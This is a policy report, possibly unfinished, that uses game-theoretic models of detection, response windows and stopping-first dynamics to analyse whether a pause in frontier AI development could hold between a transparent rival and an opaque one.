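# Stability of AI restraint between a transparent rival and an opaque rival

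## What it means for one rival to be easier to watch

Restraint in AI development means slowing or stopping work that makes the most capable ("frontier") AI systems more capable. Stopping completely is called a pause. Companies and governments that talk about restraint usually say they would hold back if their rivals did too. Such a promise depends on what each side can find out about the other, and one side can usually find out more. In this report, the transparent side is the one whose conduct outsiders can readily see, and the opaque side is the one whose conduct they cannot. These terms don't imply honesty or bad faith, since an opaque developer may be fully keeping its promise even though outsiders can't tell.

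The heads of two leading AI companies stated the condition publicly at Davos in January 2026. Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if all the other big AI companies were willing. Nonzero's *Which AI Titan should you root for?* quotes his answer as "I think so." He added that a stop by one company, one nation or even the whole West would be "no use unless the whole world agrees", at least on minimum standards.

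At the same meeting, Hassabis shared a stage with Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. According to the World Economic Forum's transcript, Hassabis thought a slightly slower pace might be good but would need coordination. He expected AI to match people across the board in five to ten years, and Amodei wished it would take that long. When the moderator pointed out that Amodei could just slow down, Amodei answered that geopolitical adversaries were building the same technology at a similar pace and that it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement" with them. If the United States stopped selling China advanced chips, he said, the competition would be between him and Hassabis, and he was confident the two could work it out.

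Both men have since kept to roughly this position. In September, Hassabis said the "direction is correct" in Amodei's proposal for a slowdown (Hindustan Times, *After Musk and Altman, Google DeepMind founder backs Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, 2026). In December, Amodei supported a pause only as part of a verifiable global freeze that includes China (Betz, *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*, 2026).

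Suppose two developers each say they would slow down if the other did, and both mean it. One works where outsiders would notice a stop within weeks, because staff talk, customers complain and reporters ask. The other can run or idle a data centre without anyone outside knowing which. Amodei spoke of enforcing an agreement rather than of seeing whether a rival keeps it, but nobody can enforce a limit without being able to see whether it is kept.

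### Conduct, capability and intention

An outsider may want to know what a rival is doing, how capable its systems are, and what it intends. A rival can be open about one of these and closed about another.

A rival's capabilities can be visible even when its conduct is not. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis proposed a US-led body that would test frontier models from any country, up to 30 days before release, for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities (Axios, *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026). Such tests would show how strong a finished model is, but not whether its maker had started training a stronger one the week before.

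A rival's conduct can be visible while its capability and intentions stay hidden. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that any project to build superintelligence (AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks) would need data centres so large that satellites and other national surveillance would easily spot them. They are probably right, but spotting the buildings would not show how good the models inside are or what the buildings are for. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a study by the research organisation RAND, note evidence that the United States may be concentrating on frontier models and China more on spreading their use. A very large Chinese data centre would be consistent with either aim.

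A rival's intentions may instead be public while its conduct is obscure. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) recounts how Eddie Wu, the head of the Chinese company Alibaba, announced a roadmap toward superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. Rivals can learn from a roadmap where a company wants to go, but very little about this month's training runs. Intentions are also easy to declare. Robert Wright, who writes Nonzero, remarked that Hassabis's answer was easy to give because nobody expected the other companies to agree any time soon.

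The effect of transparency on restraint depends on what a side can see. Seeing a rival's conduct lets a side confirm that the rival has stopped. Seeing its capability may do harm. Roussel and colleagues cite earlier modelling in which teams that know too much about each other's progress skimp on safety. They conjecture, but have not derived, that a moratorium would hold under a wider range of conditions if rivals were less sure who was ahead. If they are right, a company that publishes its test scores and hides its training schedule would do more for restraint by publishing the schedule and hiding the scores.

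### The disclosing company and the open society

The inequality usually comes up in one of two settings. In one, a company with legal duties to disclose faces a private competitor without them. A company with publicly traded shares must publish audited accounts and tell investors about events that matter to the share price. Shareholders who think it misled them can sue, and a lawsuit can make internal documents public. A privately held company shares most of this information only with its own investors, usually in confidence. Safety laws that apply to only one developer widen the gap, as do employment contracts that stop staff from speaking. But financial disclosures are mostly about money, so they may show that spending on computers fell last quarter without showing that a training run stopped.

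In the other setting, an open society faces a closed state, which in writing on AI nearly always means the United States and China. Reporters, legislators, courts, local planning offices and disgruntled former employees reveal information about an American AI project, often against the wishes of the people running it. A closed state controls the press and the courts, and broad secrecy laws can make it a crime to pass on what an engineer in Hangzhou knows.

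Transparent and opaque rivals differ by degree, since open societies run classified programmes and closed programmes leak. Katzke and Futerman argue that a superintelligence project would be very hard to hide, noting that even the Manhattan Project, the secret American effort to build the atomic bomb, lost key information to Soviet spies. A company in a closed state can also have disclosure duties, as Alibaba does because it has shares listed in Hong Kong. In practice, the transparent side differs from the opaque side mostly in how quickly and reliably outsiders would learn of a change.

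### Two orderings of the payoffs

How much it matters that one rival is easier to watch depends on what each side would do if it could be certain of the other. Game theorists describe this choice with payoffs and look for an equilibrium, a pair of choices where neither side can gain by changing only its own.

The RAND model is a convenient starting point because changing a single number switches it from one ordering to the other. Two countries each choose a baseline pace or an accelerated one that neglects risk. One of them will be first to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can substitute for human thought on most or all economically and militarily relevant tasks. The winner receives *A* and the other country receives *B*. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of winning. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to *x*. If either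 accelerates, both lose *c*, which represents the harm from accidents, misuse, loss of control or war.

With *A* = 10, *B* = 2 and *x* = 0.25 (illustrative values, not RAND's), racing against a restrained rival raises a country's expected winnings by (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) = 2. This is more than the shared cost of 1, so racing is worth it. The first figure in each cell is the payoff to the side choosing the row.

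| Shared cost *c* = 1 | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Restrain | 6, 6 | 3, 7 |
| Race | 7, 3 | 5, 5 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Racing pays more against a restrained rival (7 against 6) and more against a racing one (5 against 3), so both race and each ends with 5, though both could have had 6. Joint racing is the only equilibrium. Raise the shared cost to 3 and leave everything else alone:

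| Shared cost *c* = 3 | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Restrain | 6, 6 | 1, 5 |
| Race | 5, 1 | 3, 3 |

Here each side would rather restrain if it trusts its rival to restrain, and race if it expects its rival to race. Joint restraint and joint racing are therefore both equilibria. Each side prefers joint restraint but fears being the only one to restrain. Some writers call this a trust dilemma. Others call it a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag only by working together, so that if one leaves to chase a rabbit, the other goes hungry.

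In the trust dilemma in the second table, restraint beats racing once the chance that the rival restrains exceeds two-thirds. RAND's payoffs imply that this threshold is generally the expected gain from racing alone divided by the shared cost. When that ratio is above 1, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, and no amount of confidence in the rival's restraint makes restraint the better choice.

Katzke and Futerman use more optimistic payoffs: 10 for joint restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 for racing together and 0 for restraint alone. A side should then restrain if it thinks the chance that its rival will also restrain is above about 11%. (Their printed table swaps the two mixed outcomes, which would make restraint best whatever the rival does.) They conclude that verification could be far from perfect and still work. The reasoning is sound, but the 67% threshold also comes from a trust dilemma,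 and it requires much more of verification. Their optimistic result depends on the assumption that the damage from a race would far outweigh anything a side could win by racing.

Unequal visibility causes different problems in the two games. In a prisoner's dilemma, learning that a rival has stopped gives a side no reason to stop. Restraint lasts only if the game is repeated and the sides can retaliate. RAND analyzes a repeated version in which both countries keep to the baseline until one accelerates, after which both accelerate permanently. Abraham and colleagues point out that such punishment works only if each country can detect the other's cheating. If the transparent side cheats, its rival retaliates at once, but the opaque side can cheat and keep gaining until it is detected.

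In a trust dilemma, neither side wants to cheat, but restraint can still fail. The opaque side can see the transparent side stop and is content to stop too, while the transparent side has to guess whether its rival will stop. This difference is a change to RAND's model, which gives both countries the same information. If the transparent side puts the chance that its rival stops at 60%, then on the second table it races. The opaque side sees this and races too, and each gets 3 instead of 6. Because the doubt is on the transparent side, opening itself further would only reassure a rival that was not worried.

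### Which ordering fits AI

Most people who think a pause is hopeless describe a prisoner's dilemma, even if they don't use the term. The 2026 forum post *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* presents two such arguments and then disputes them. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that arms control around superintelligence would be extremely unstable because "breakout", a secret advance made while the other side keeps to the pause, is too easy. Hunter Ash argued that nuclear deterrence offers no precedent because a state can own a bomb without firing it, whereas building superintelligence is the same as using it, and the loser gets no chance to retaliate. The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, has likewise said that a moratorium would give China an enormous advantage.

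Katzke and Futerman reply that the assumptions used to justify racing are also reasons not to race. If superintelligence would overwhelm any military, rivals have reason to attack the project before it finishes, loss of control would threaten the builders themselves, and whoever controlled the superintelligence could overturn the government at home. A state that understood this would not want to build superintelligence even if its rival had stopped.

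The forum post makes the disagreement easier to resolve by calculating when one game becomes the other. It sets the value of nobody building at zero and assumes that victory is as good as defeat is bad. If losing control is nine times as bad as winning is good, the race becomes a stag hunt once the chance of losing control passes 10%. If losing control is only as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 50%, close to where Ash wanted it. The disagreement is therefore largely about how bad and how likely the worst outcome is, and only partly about the character of rivals. According to the post, Amodei and Elon Musk have both given probabilities of 10% or more.

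Roussel and colleagues also get both orderings from one model. They assume that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe and measure the harm from that catastrophe as a multiple of the value of a safe win. For two equally capable states in a winner-takes-all contest with little doubt about the technology, their formulas imply that both race if this multiple is below roughly 1.6. Above roughly 8.9, each would pause even if its rival did not, so watching the rival hardly matters. Visibility would matter most between those values, where each state's choice depends on whether it believes the other will stop. When one state is well ahead, there is also a case in which the leader pauses and the laggard races to overtake it, which better visibility would not prevent because the laggard wants to race.

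It is unclear which band the United States and China are in, because nobody has measured the costs, and what matters is each government's belief about them. In *The Selfish Moratorium*, Roussel and colleagues say that the room for a moratorium looks limited at present but may be growing, and they concede that problems of trust and verification could still block one. The Davos remarks are weak evidence of a trust dilemma. A leader in one would truthfully say "I would stop if the others did", but a leader in a prisoner's dilemma would have every reason to say the same. This is also a problem for Katzke and Futerman's suggestion that states could build trust largely by showing each other that they are rational. Knowing that a rival is rational reassures a state only if it also knows what the rival wants, and intention is the hardest of the three things to observe.

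Three questions remain. Does the opaque rival do better under a pause than the transparent one? Does opacity create enough mistrust to end restraint even when neither side cheats? Can voluntary disclosure or inspections make up for the opacity?

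## Models of secret cheating during a pause

Whether an opaque rival does better under a pause depends on what it could gain by secretly breaking it and on whether the other side would find out in time to respond. The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models this for two countries, a leader and a follower, that agree to stop making their AI more capable while they continue safety research. Wittman's earlier work on arms control, *Arms Control Verification and Other Games Involving Imperfect Detection*, identified the factors that sustain an agreement when no outside authority enforces it. Gan adds a deadline that moves closer as the pause goes on.

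### Gan's agreement game

The leader proposes how closely to monitor the pause, and the follower accepts or refuses. If the follower refuses, both race. If it accepts, each country pays for monitoring in advance and then decides, without seeing the other's decision, whether to keep the pause or attempt a breakout. If monitors discover one country's breakout early enough, the other country can restart its own programme, and the two end up in an open race. If they discover it too late or not at all, the breakout succeeds.

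| What happens | Symbol | Payoff to the country |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep the pause | *C* | 2.5 |
| It breaks out and the rival does not respond in time | *T* | 3.2 |
| Both race | *R* | 1.0 |
| It waits while the rival breaks out | *S* | 0.6 |

Gan builds these payoffs from simpler assumptions. Survival is worth 1 to each country. Strategic control is worth another 4, which the two share equally unless one breaks out. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Developing subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2. Mutual restraint is then worth 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5, and a successful breakout is worth 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2. Gan says that no evidence guides the values for survival and control.

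With these payoffs, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If a lone breakout carried a 35% chance of catastrophe instead of 20%, it would be worth slightly less than mutual restraint under Gan's formula, and the game would be a trust dilemma. Secret cheating is therefore a problem mainly with a government that thinks it could break out fairly safely.

### How much detection deters a breakout

The breach detection rate, *m*, is the monthly rate at which a breakout would come to light. The response window, *w*, is the number of months in which the other side can still respond effectively. Gan assumes that discoveries arrive at random at a constant rate, so the chance that none arrives within the window is exp(−*mw*). A country that cheats on a faithful rival can therefore expect

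*R* + (*T* − *R*) × exp(−*mw*).

The country complies if this is no more than *C*. Rearranging gives the deterrence condition:

*m* ≥ ξ/*w*, where ξ = ln[(*T* − *R*)/(*C* − *R*)].

The quantity ξ measures how tempting a breakout is compared with keeping the pause. With Gan's payoffs, it is ln(2.2/1.5), or about 0.383. The response window at the start of the pause is 12 months, so the required detection rate is about 0.032 a month. At that rate, monitors would take 31 months on average to find a breakout and would have only a 32% chance of finding it within the window. That chance is enough because a cheater risks losing 1.5 to gain 0.7.

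If a country cheated anyway, its breakout would succeed 68% of the time. To hold this figure to 10%, a government would need a detection rate of about 0.19 a month, six times the minimum. Defence planners tend to prepare for what a rival could do, whatever its incentives, so many would probably insist on a rate closer to the higher one.

Monitoring also lowers each country's payoff, which limits how much of it the countries will accept. In Gan's model, the reduction is 27 times the detection rate. At the minimum rate at the start of the pause, each country loses 0.86, more than half of the 1.5 it gains by not racing. Above about 0.056 a month, monitoring would cancel the whole gain and both countries would rather race.

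Gan's price may be too high. In 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, proposed Plan A, a verified US–China agreement. Rodriguez and Cox put its initial monitoring hardware at single-digit billions of dollars, which might add 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data centre. However, Gan's price covers only resources. It leaves out the risk that inspectors might learn military secrets, which the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman regard as a main reason why arms control is rare.

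### When one side is harder to watch

Gan gives both countries the same detection rate. The variation below, including its numbers, is this report's own. Suppose that a breakout by the transparent side would be detected at a rate of 0.10 a month, or after ten months on average. A breakout by the opaque side would be detected at a rate of 0.01 a month, or after more than eight years on average. Detection comes from ordinary life on each side, such as reporters, courts and talkative staff, so nobody has to pay for it. Both sides have a 12-month response window and Gan's payoffs.

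| | Transparent side | Opaque side |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate per month | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Chance of discovery within 12 months | 70% | 11% |
| Expected payoff from cheating | 1.66 | 2.95 |
| Payoff from complying | 2.50 | 2.50 |

The transparent side complies and the opaque side cheats. Each side considers only its own chance of discovery, so the agreement has to deter each one separately. The average detection rate is 0.055, well above the required 0.032, and two countries that both had the average rate would both comply. Making the transparent side easier to watch would not stop the cheating, because that side already complies and the opaque side's calculation would stay the same. The result is the same whenever the opaque side's rate is below 0.032 and the transparent side's is above it.

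If the transparent side keeps the pause, the opaque side gets 2.95 by cheating, 0.45 more than the 2.5 it gets by complying. The transparent side, however, has an 11% chance of discovering the breakout and getting 1.0, and otherwise gets 0.6, so its expected payoff is about 0.65. Racing would give it 1.0, so it refuses the agreement, and the opaque side gets 1.0 as well. The ability to cheat unseen therefore leaves the opaque side with 1.5 less than it would get if both sides kept the pause.

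An opaque government that understood this would want to be easier to watch. If improving detection reduces payoffs as much as Gan assumes, raising the rate at which its cheating is detected from 0.01 to 0.032 would lower each country's payoff by about 0.59, to 1.91. That is almost twice what each would get from racing.

Some writers on AI policy already reason like the transparent side in this example. In June 2026, the Australian Institute of International Affairs commentary *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* raised the question of whether Washington would accept a freeze if it could not confirm that Beijing was honouring it. Dodge, Payne and Hochberg (2026), in *Arms Control, Allied Assurance, and Russia’s War in Ukraine*, answer firmly that it would not. They expect American companies to obey any AI treaty because courts would enforce it, and the Chinese Communist Party to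 ensure that Chinese companies do not. They also say that inspectors cannot usefully count computing time, model weights (the learned numbers that make up an AI model) or engineering talent.

Refusing a pause is right if cheating by the opaque side would almost never be detected, but that is the weakest premise in the case for refusing. Rodriguez and Cox report that about 99% of the computing power relevant to AI sits in large data centres that governments could declare, so inspectors who could visit those sites would not need to count skilled workers.

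The refusal also depends on the transparent side being sure that its rival will cheat. In Gan's game each country knows the other's payoffs, but real governments have to guess them. In the example above, the transparent side does best by keeping the pause if it thinks the chance of cheating is below about 70%. An opaque rival can therefore gain from secrecy when the other side is unsure enough to keep the pause.

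### The shrinking response window

The response window gets shorter during a pause even if both countries comply. In Gan's model, the follower starts six months behind the leader. If it starts cheating on the first day, it needs 12 months to reach the level at which the leader stopped. Catching up takes longer than six months because 81% of the follower's early progress comes from the spread of the leader's knowledge, and there is less left to learn as the gap closes.

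Gan assumes that computing power keeps doubling every six months during the pause, which doubles research capacity every year. A follower that waits two years before cheating has the same capability as at the start of the pause but four times the research capacity, and it catches up in 5.74 months.

The first four columns below give Gan's results. The last one applies the opaque side's detection rate of 0.01 to a follower.

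| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Detection rate needed | Value of cooperating, less monitoring cost | Opaque follower's payoff from cheating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 1.64 | 2.95 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 | 1.49 | 2.99 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | 1.30 | 3.02 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.04 | 3.05 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.70 | 3.08 |

Racing is worth 1.0, so the countries would still pay for enough monitoring at month 18 but not at month 24. They stop being willing to pay at month 18.9, when the window falls to 6.89 months. This limit comes earlier, at month 14.8, if the leader needs a month to restart its programme, and at month 10.9 if it needs two. Halving the price of monitoring extends cooperation to month 31.8, while doubling it rules out an agreement from the beginning. Plan A calls for a five-year pause, which is longer than cooperation lasts in any of these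 cases.

The dates are only as reliable as the assumptions behind them, but the mechanism seems sound. The capability gap between two countries can stay exactly the same while the time available to respond shrinks. Opacity makes this worse, because a government that can't see how many chips its rival has added can't tell how little time it has left.

A transparent leader can lengthen the window by keeping its methods secret. In Gan's simulation, halving the rate at which knowledge spreads to the follower increases the initial catch-up time from 12 to 14.9 months. So the leader would benefit from letting outsiders confirm that its training runs have stopped without revealing how they worked.

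Another remedy is to pause AI development further from dangerous capabilities. *AI breakout time*, a forum post from September 2026, proposes setting the permitted level of AI so that a rogue developer would need at least two or three years to reach gravely dangerous capabilities. This follows the old nuclear deal with Iran, which aimed to keep that country at least a year from a bomb. With Gan's payoffs, a three-year response window would lower the required detection rate to 0.011 a month, almost exactly the detection rate for the opaque side in the example, so a long enough window could make up for very poor visibility.

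A pause with a three-year margin would require large sacrifices. The post's author believes that, at current rates, AI capable of improving itself without human help is only one or two years away, so the pause would have to undo some existing progress. The author suggests destroying the weights of GPT-6 and of Anthropic's strongest models, and limiting how many chips anyone may hold so that the margin shrinks more slowly.

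### Whether the opaque side leads or follows

Most writers who call China the opaque side also think it is behind, as Dodge and colleagues do. In Gan's game, being behind can make cheating more tempting. If the leader would take 55% of control both in an open race and under the pause, the follower has less to lose when an agreement collapses. For a 12-month window, Gan's formulas then require a detection rate of 0.040 for the follower and 0.024 for the leader. An opaque follower would therefore need closer monitoring than the leader, even though it is harder to monitor. Cooperation in this case ends at month 10.8 instead of 18.9.

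It is less clear that a follower would gain much from overtaking. Gan simulates a follower that cheats from the first day of a 36-month pause while the leader complies. The follower passes the leader's frozen level, but the leader restarts on schedule and is still first, at month 39.6, to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The payoff of 3.2 for a successful breakout therefore depends on the assumption that even a temporary lead is valuable, perhaps because a country could use it before either side builds such AI. If only finishing first matters, a follower's secret programme is much less of a threat, and a transparent leader could tolerate a good deal of opacity in its rival.

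A hidden programme might be large enough to do what Gan describes. In Gan's simulation, the follower's own research equals what 1.7% of the leader's computing power would produce. A commenter on *Additional research for Plan A* (2026), a post from the AI Futures Project, quotes the project's estimate that China could secretly gather between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power, without giving the United States unambiguous evidence, if it began diverting chips a year before an agreement. The top of that range is comparable to Gan's follower, but the bottom is far too small. The project's staff disagreed about the estimate and say they remain very uncertain.

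Rodriguez and Cox argue that a project running on smuggled chips couldn't keep pace with the open ones. This is less reassuring during a full pause, when the open projects have stopped.

Unlike an opaque follower, an opaque leader doesn't have to catch up, so the danger depends on how far it must pull ahead before the other side can no longer respond. Suppose it must pull ahead by as much progress as a leader would make in the first 12 months of unrestrained development. Gan finds that growing computing power would then cut the window for answering a leader's breakout to 3.86 months by month 24, compared with 5.74 months for a follower's. The required detection rate would be 0.099 for an opaque leader and 0.067 for an opaque follower. If a leader would need more than about 15.5 months' worth of progress for a decisive advantage, the follower is the greater worry for as long as cooperation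 lasts.

Closely matched rivals have even less time. A follower six months behind, but with as much computing power as the leader, would catch up in 4.4 months if it began cheating at the start of the pause. Deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in Gan's main example. If rivals are equally capable, any secret advance immediately puts the cheater ahead, so an agreement between them can work only if a small lead is not decisive. At Gan's price for monitoring, the agreement never works if a six-month lead is enough to win. Two leading AI companies in the same country may well be more closely matched than the United States and China are.

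### Whether the transparent side would respond

The prospect of discovery deters cheating only if the other side would respond by restarting. It would under Gan's main payoffs, where racing is worth 1.0 and waiting 0.6. Fear of catastrophe can reverse that preference. In Gan's separate simulation of AI development, a race from the beginning of the pause carries an 80% risk of catastrophe, compared with 2.3% for a 36-month pause that both sides keep. At 80%, the leader would rather let a cheating rival go ahead alone than join the race. The rival would know this, so no amount of monitoring would deter it.

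Safety research during the pause gradually makes racing less self-destructive, so the threat to restart becomes credible after 6.1 months. By month 10.4 the response window is too short, so the agreement works for only about four months. If a race carries a 28% risk instead, the threat is credible from the first day. But the pause then prevents so little harm that, at Gan's price for monitoring, cooperation ends almost immediately.

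The American strategist Fred Iklé made a political version of this objection in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960), a study for RAND. He considered what would follow the discovery of a breach and concluded that the risk of discovery deters only a violator who fears consequences that outweigh the gains. He developed the point in "After Detection—What?", a January 1961 *Foreign Affairs* article mainly about a proposed ban on nuclear tests.

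*Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* (Roberts, 2001) recounts Iklé's argument that a violator may expect to "discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction". The injured country may have other policies that it doesn't want to endanger, and the public around the world soon forgets violations. A serious response would require the injured country to spend more on defence and accept a more dangerous military competition. Iklé expected doves to resist such a response because it might lead to nuclear war. Similarly, the people who worked hardest for an AI pause might be the least willing to end it after a violation.

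In another variant of Gan's game, also not Gan's own, the transparent side responds to only half of the breakouts it discovers in time. This raises the required detection rate at the start of the pause from 0.032 to 0.084 a month. If the transparent side responds to fewer than about 32% of these breakouts, even certain detection is not enough.

A slow response to cheating can be as bad as none. The US State Department declared Russia in violation of the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in every annual report from 2014 to 2017, according to Russia Matters, but the United States did not leave the treaty until 2019. A delay that long would exceed every response window in Gan's calculations. Dodge and colleagues cite the Treaty of Versailles, which Germany violated without serious consequences even though the other parties knew.

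Iklé also distinguished between responses that restore the military position from before the agreement and responses that punish the violator. He thought restoration was a weak deterrent, and described the cheater's view of it as "heads you lose, tails we're even". Gan's restart is a restoration, because it puts both countries back in the race they would have had without an agreement. But a cheater who is caught loses the 1.5 that the pause was worth to it, so a 32% chance of discovery can be enough to deter cheating. Iklé's description fits a violator who never valued the agreement. A heavier penalty could deter that kind of violator or make up for rare discoveries.

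The strongest reason to doubt that Iklé's pessimism carries over to AI is that ending an AI pause would be politically easier than rearming. To rearm, a government has to find the money and persuade voters to spend it, whereas to end a pause it mostly has to let companies return to work they already wanted to do. Dodge and colleagues themselves describe an American administration publicly committed to winning the AI race, which would need little persuading to end a pause.

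Roberts's evidence on arms control is mixed. Sanctions and standing bodies for handling violations barely existed in 1961, but governments had both by 2001. The American negotiator Robert Gallucci partly credited sanctions for North Korea's concessions in the 1990s nuclear crisis. Yet Roberts found few cases in which a violator had returned to compliance without a change of regime.

The quality of the evidence may be a bigger obstacle than the will to act. In Gan's game, every discovery is true and public. Roberts describes how US allies came to distrust American claims about violations, partly because the Reagan administration failed to convince them that the Soviet Union and its allies were using chemical and biological weapons in Asia. Senator Malcolm Wallop complained in 1983 that the debate over Soviet violations had got lost in technical and legal quibbles. The Plan A estimate covers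 what China could do without leaving "unambiguous evidence", and if the evidence is ambiguous, anyone who would prefer not to respond has a reason to wait.

### False alarms and mutual suspicion

In Gan's model, monitors never raise a false alarm. Real monitors would, and a false alarm could end a pause that both sides were keeping. If there were a 1% chance of a false alarm each month and any false alarm led to a restart, a 36-month pause would have about a 30% chance of ending by mistake. A false alarm about an opaque side is more likely to end the pause, because outsiders have fewer ways to check an innocent explanation. Gan also doesn't address what a government should conclude when monitors find nothing for many months.

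The game treats each review of the agreement separately. Gan notes that repeated renewals might make cooperation easier, as repetition does in RAND's model. Repetition would help only if the other side could still bargain after a breakout.

Enough monitoring turns the prisoner's dilemma into a trust dilemma, in which racing is still an equilibrium. At Gan's minimum rate of 0.032, a country that is certain its rival is complying is indifferent between complying and cheating, so any doubt makes cheating the better choice. If the rate were 0.055 for both, each would comply if it thought the other was at least 36% likely to be complying. More monitoring lets an agreement survive more doubt, but each side still needs some reason to believe that the other has stopped.

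## Models of stopping first when only one side's stop is seen

One side could give the other that reason by visibly stopping first. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) work out when this is worth doing. They start from the Davos remarks by Hassabis and Amodei and model two competing AI companies, though they think the model may also apply to the United States and China. Nobody secretly breaks a pause in this model, as the rival does in Gan's game, but restraint can still fail because neither company wants to stop first.

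Each company improves its technology at a steady speed until it stops, and it can't restart. After stopping, it keeps earning money from what it has already built. Its profits rise with its own technology and fall as its rival's improves. Until both companies have stopped, both face the risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. A company that stops alone therefore falls behind while still facing the risk from its rival's development.

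### When each side sees the other stop at once

At every moment, a company weighs how fast further development raises its profits against the hazard, which is the risk of disaster per unit of time. At some level of technology, the hazard becomes high enough that a company would want to stop even if its rival had stopped developing. Fudenberg and Koh show that two companies never go beyond this level if each sees the other's development perfectly. At this level, a company that stops knows that its rival will see this and want to stop too. Neither continues because stopping together is better than going on.

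Competition still pushes this ceiling up. In one of their examples, the companies share a prize that grows with the technology at a rate of 0.3, while the hazard starts at 0.2 and climbs at a rate of 0.4. If the companies always split the prize equally, they stop when the hazard reaches 0.3. If being ahead brings a moderately larger share, they continue until it reaches 0.8. So perfect visibility limits the race, but the companies may accept a lot of danger before they stop.

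### When the rival takes time to notice

Fudenberg and Koh then add a delay before a company learns that its rival has stopped. News of a stop arrives at random at the stop visibility rate, ω, so the average delay is 1/ω. The news is always true, but it doesn't reveal when the rival stopped. A company that has heard nothing can't tell whether its rival is still racing or has stopped and the news hasn't arrived.

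In their main worked example, a company's own development raises its profits at a rate α = 0.5 and its rival's development lowers them at a rate β = 0.25. The company discounts the future at a rate *r* = 0.1, and the hazard is constant at λ = 1. The model has no fixed unit of time, but it is easiest to read these as yearly rates. Disaster then arrives after one year of racing on average. (The values break one of the paper's stated conditions, *r* > α − β, but the payoffs below stay finite because the hazard is so high.)

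The payoffs are in multiples of a company's current annual profit:

| Course of events | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Both stop now | 1/*r* | 10 |
| Both race forever | *V*R = 1/(*r* + λ − α + β) | 1.18 |
| It stops, the rival never does | *V*S(0) = 1/(*r* + λ + β) | 0.74 |
| It stops, the rival stops on noticing | *V*S(ω) = *V*S(0) + [1/*r* − *V*S(0)] × ω/(ω + *r* + λ + β) | 4.68 at ω = 1 |
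| The rival has stopped, it stops on noticing | *V*W(ω) = (*r* + ω)/[*r*(ω + *r* + λ − α)] | 6.88 at ω = 1 |

Because λ is greater than α, each company wants to stop if it knows the other has stopped, so the situation is a trust dilemma from the start.

Stopping first beats racing forever when *V*S(ω) exceeds *V*R, which happens when ω is above

ω̄ = *r*α/(λ − α + β) = 1/15.

Below this threshold, racing forever is an equilibrium. A company that stopped would probably suffer the disaster before its rival noticed, so both keep racing. Both could do well by stopping at the same moment, but neither can arrange this alone. Fudenberg and Koh prove that above the threshold, both companies eventually stop in every equilibrium of this example.

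At the threshold of 1/15, the rival takes an average of 15 years to notice a stop and has only about a 6% chance of noticing before disaster strikes. That small chance is enough to justify stopping first because racing forever is nearly worthless and a joint stop is worth 10. The threshold falls further if the hazard rises or if a rival's progress reduces profits more, since both make an endless race even worse.

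Even above the threshold, the companies may not stop promptly. Each would rather stop second, because the second to stop keeps improving its technology in the meantime. At ω = 1, stopping second is worth 6.88 and stopping first is worth 4.68. The result is a war of attrition, in which each company holds out, hoping the other will stop first. Faster news reduces the reward for holding out, and when news is fast enough, the expected overshoot past the ceiling is at most roughly proportional to the average delay.

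### When only one side's stop is visible

Fudenberg and Koh give both companies the same visibility. The extension to unequal visibility and its arithmetic are this report's own. Suppose a stop by the transparent side is discovered at a rate of 1 per year, or after one year on average, and a stop by the opaque side at a rate of 0.02 per year, or after 50 years on average. Everything else is the same as in the example.

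The opaque side can expect about 0.88 from stopping first and 1.18 from racing forever, so it won't stop first. Two sides this opaque could race until disaster struck, even if both were reciprocators, meaning that each would stop once it knew that the other had. But the transparent side gets 4.68 by stopping first, so it will not race forever if each side knows that the other is a reciprocator. One transparent side is therefore enough to make perpetual racing unstable. Fudenberg and Koh's proof applies here because it needs only one company that would gain by stopping.

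Only one side has to stop first here, so whether a pause can work depends on how well the more transparent side can be watched, whereas in Gan's game it depended on the more opaque side.

The opaque side gets the better of the bargain. If it races until it sees that the transparent side has stopped, its payoff is 6.88, about 2.2 more than the transparent side's. The gap depends only on how fast news of the transparent side's stop travels:

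| Average delay in seeing the transparent side stop | 1 year (ω = 1) | 3 months (ω = 4) | 5 weeks (ω = 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparent side, stopping first | 4.68 | 7.66 | 8.90 |
| Opaque side, stopping on noticing | 6.88 | 8.91 | 9.53 |
| Gap | 2.19 | 1.25 | 0.63 |
| Chance of disaster before the opaque side stops | 50% | 20% | 9% |

So opacity is an advantage here, even though restraint follows and nobody breaks a promise. The transparent side can reduce that advantage on its own by making its stop easier to see, which nearly doubles its own payoff and also raises its rival's. If outsiders would notice a stop by an open company within weeks, the last column is the most realistic.

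The outcome is worse in the bottom row, where, with a year's delay, disaster is as likely as not to come before the opaque side stops. This hurts the opaque side too. If it were sure that the transparent side was stopping today, it would do best to stop today as well and receive 10 instead of 6.88. It gains by waiting only if it has enough doubt that the transparent side will stop.

### How much trust a first stop needs

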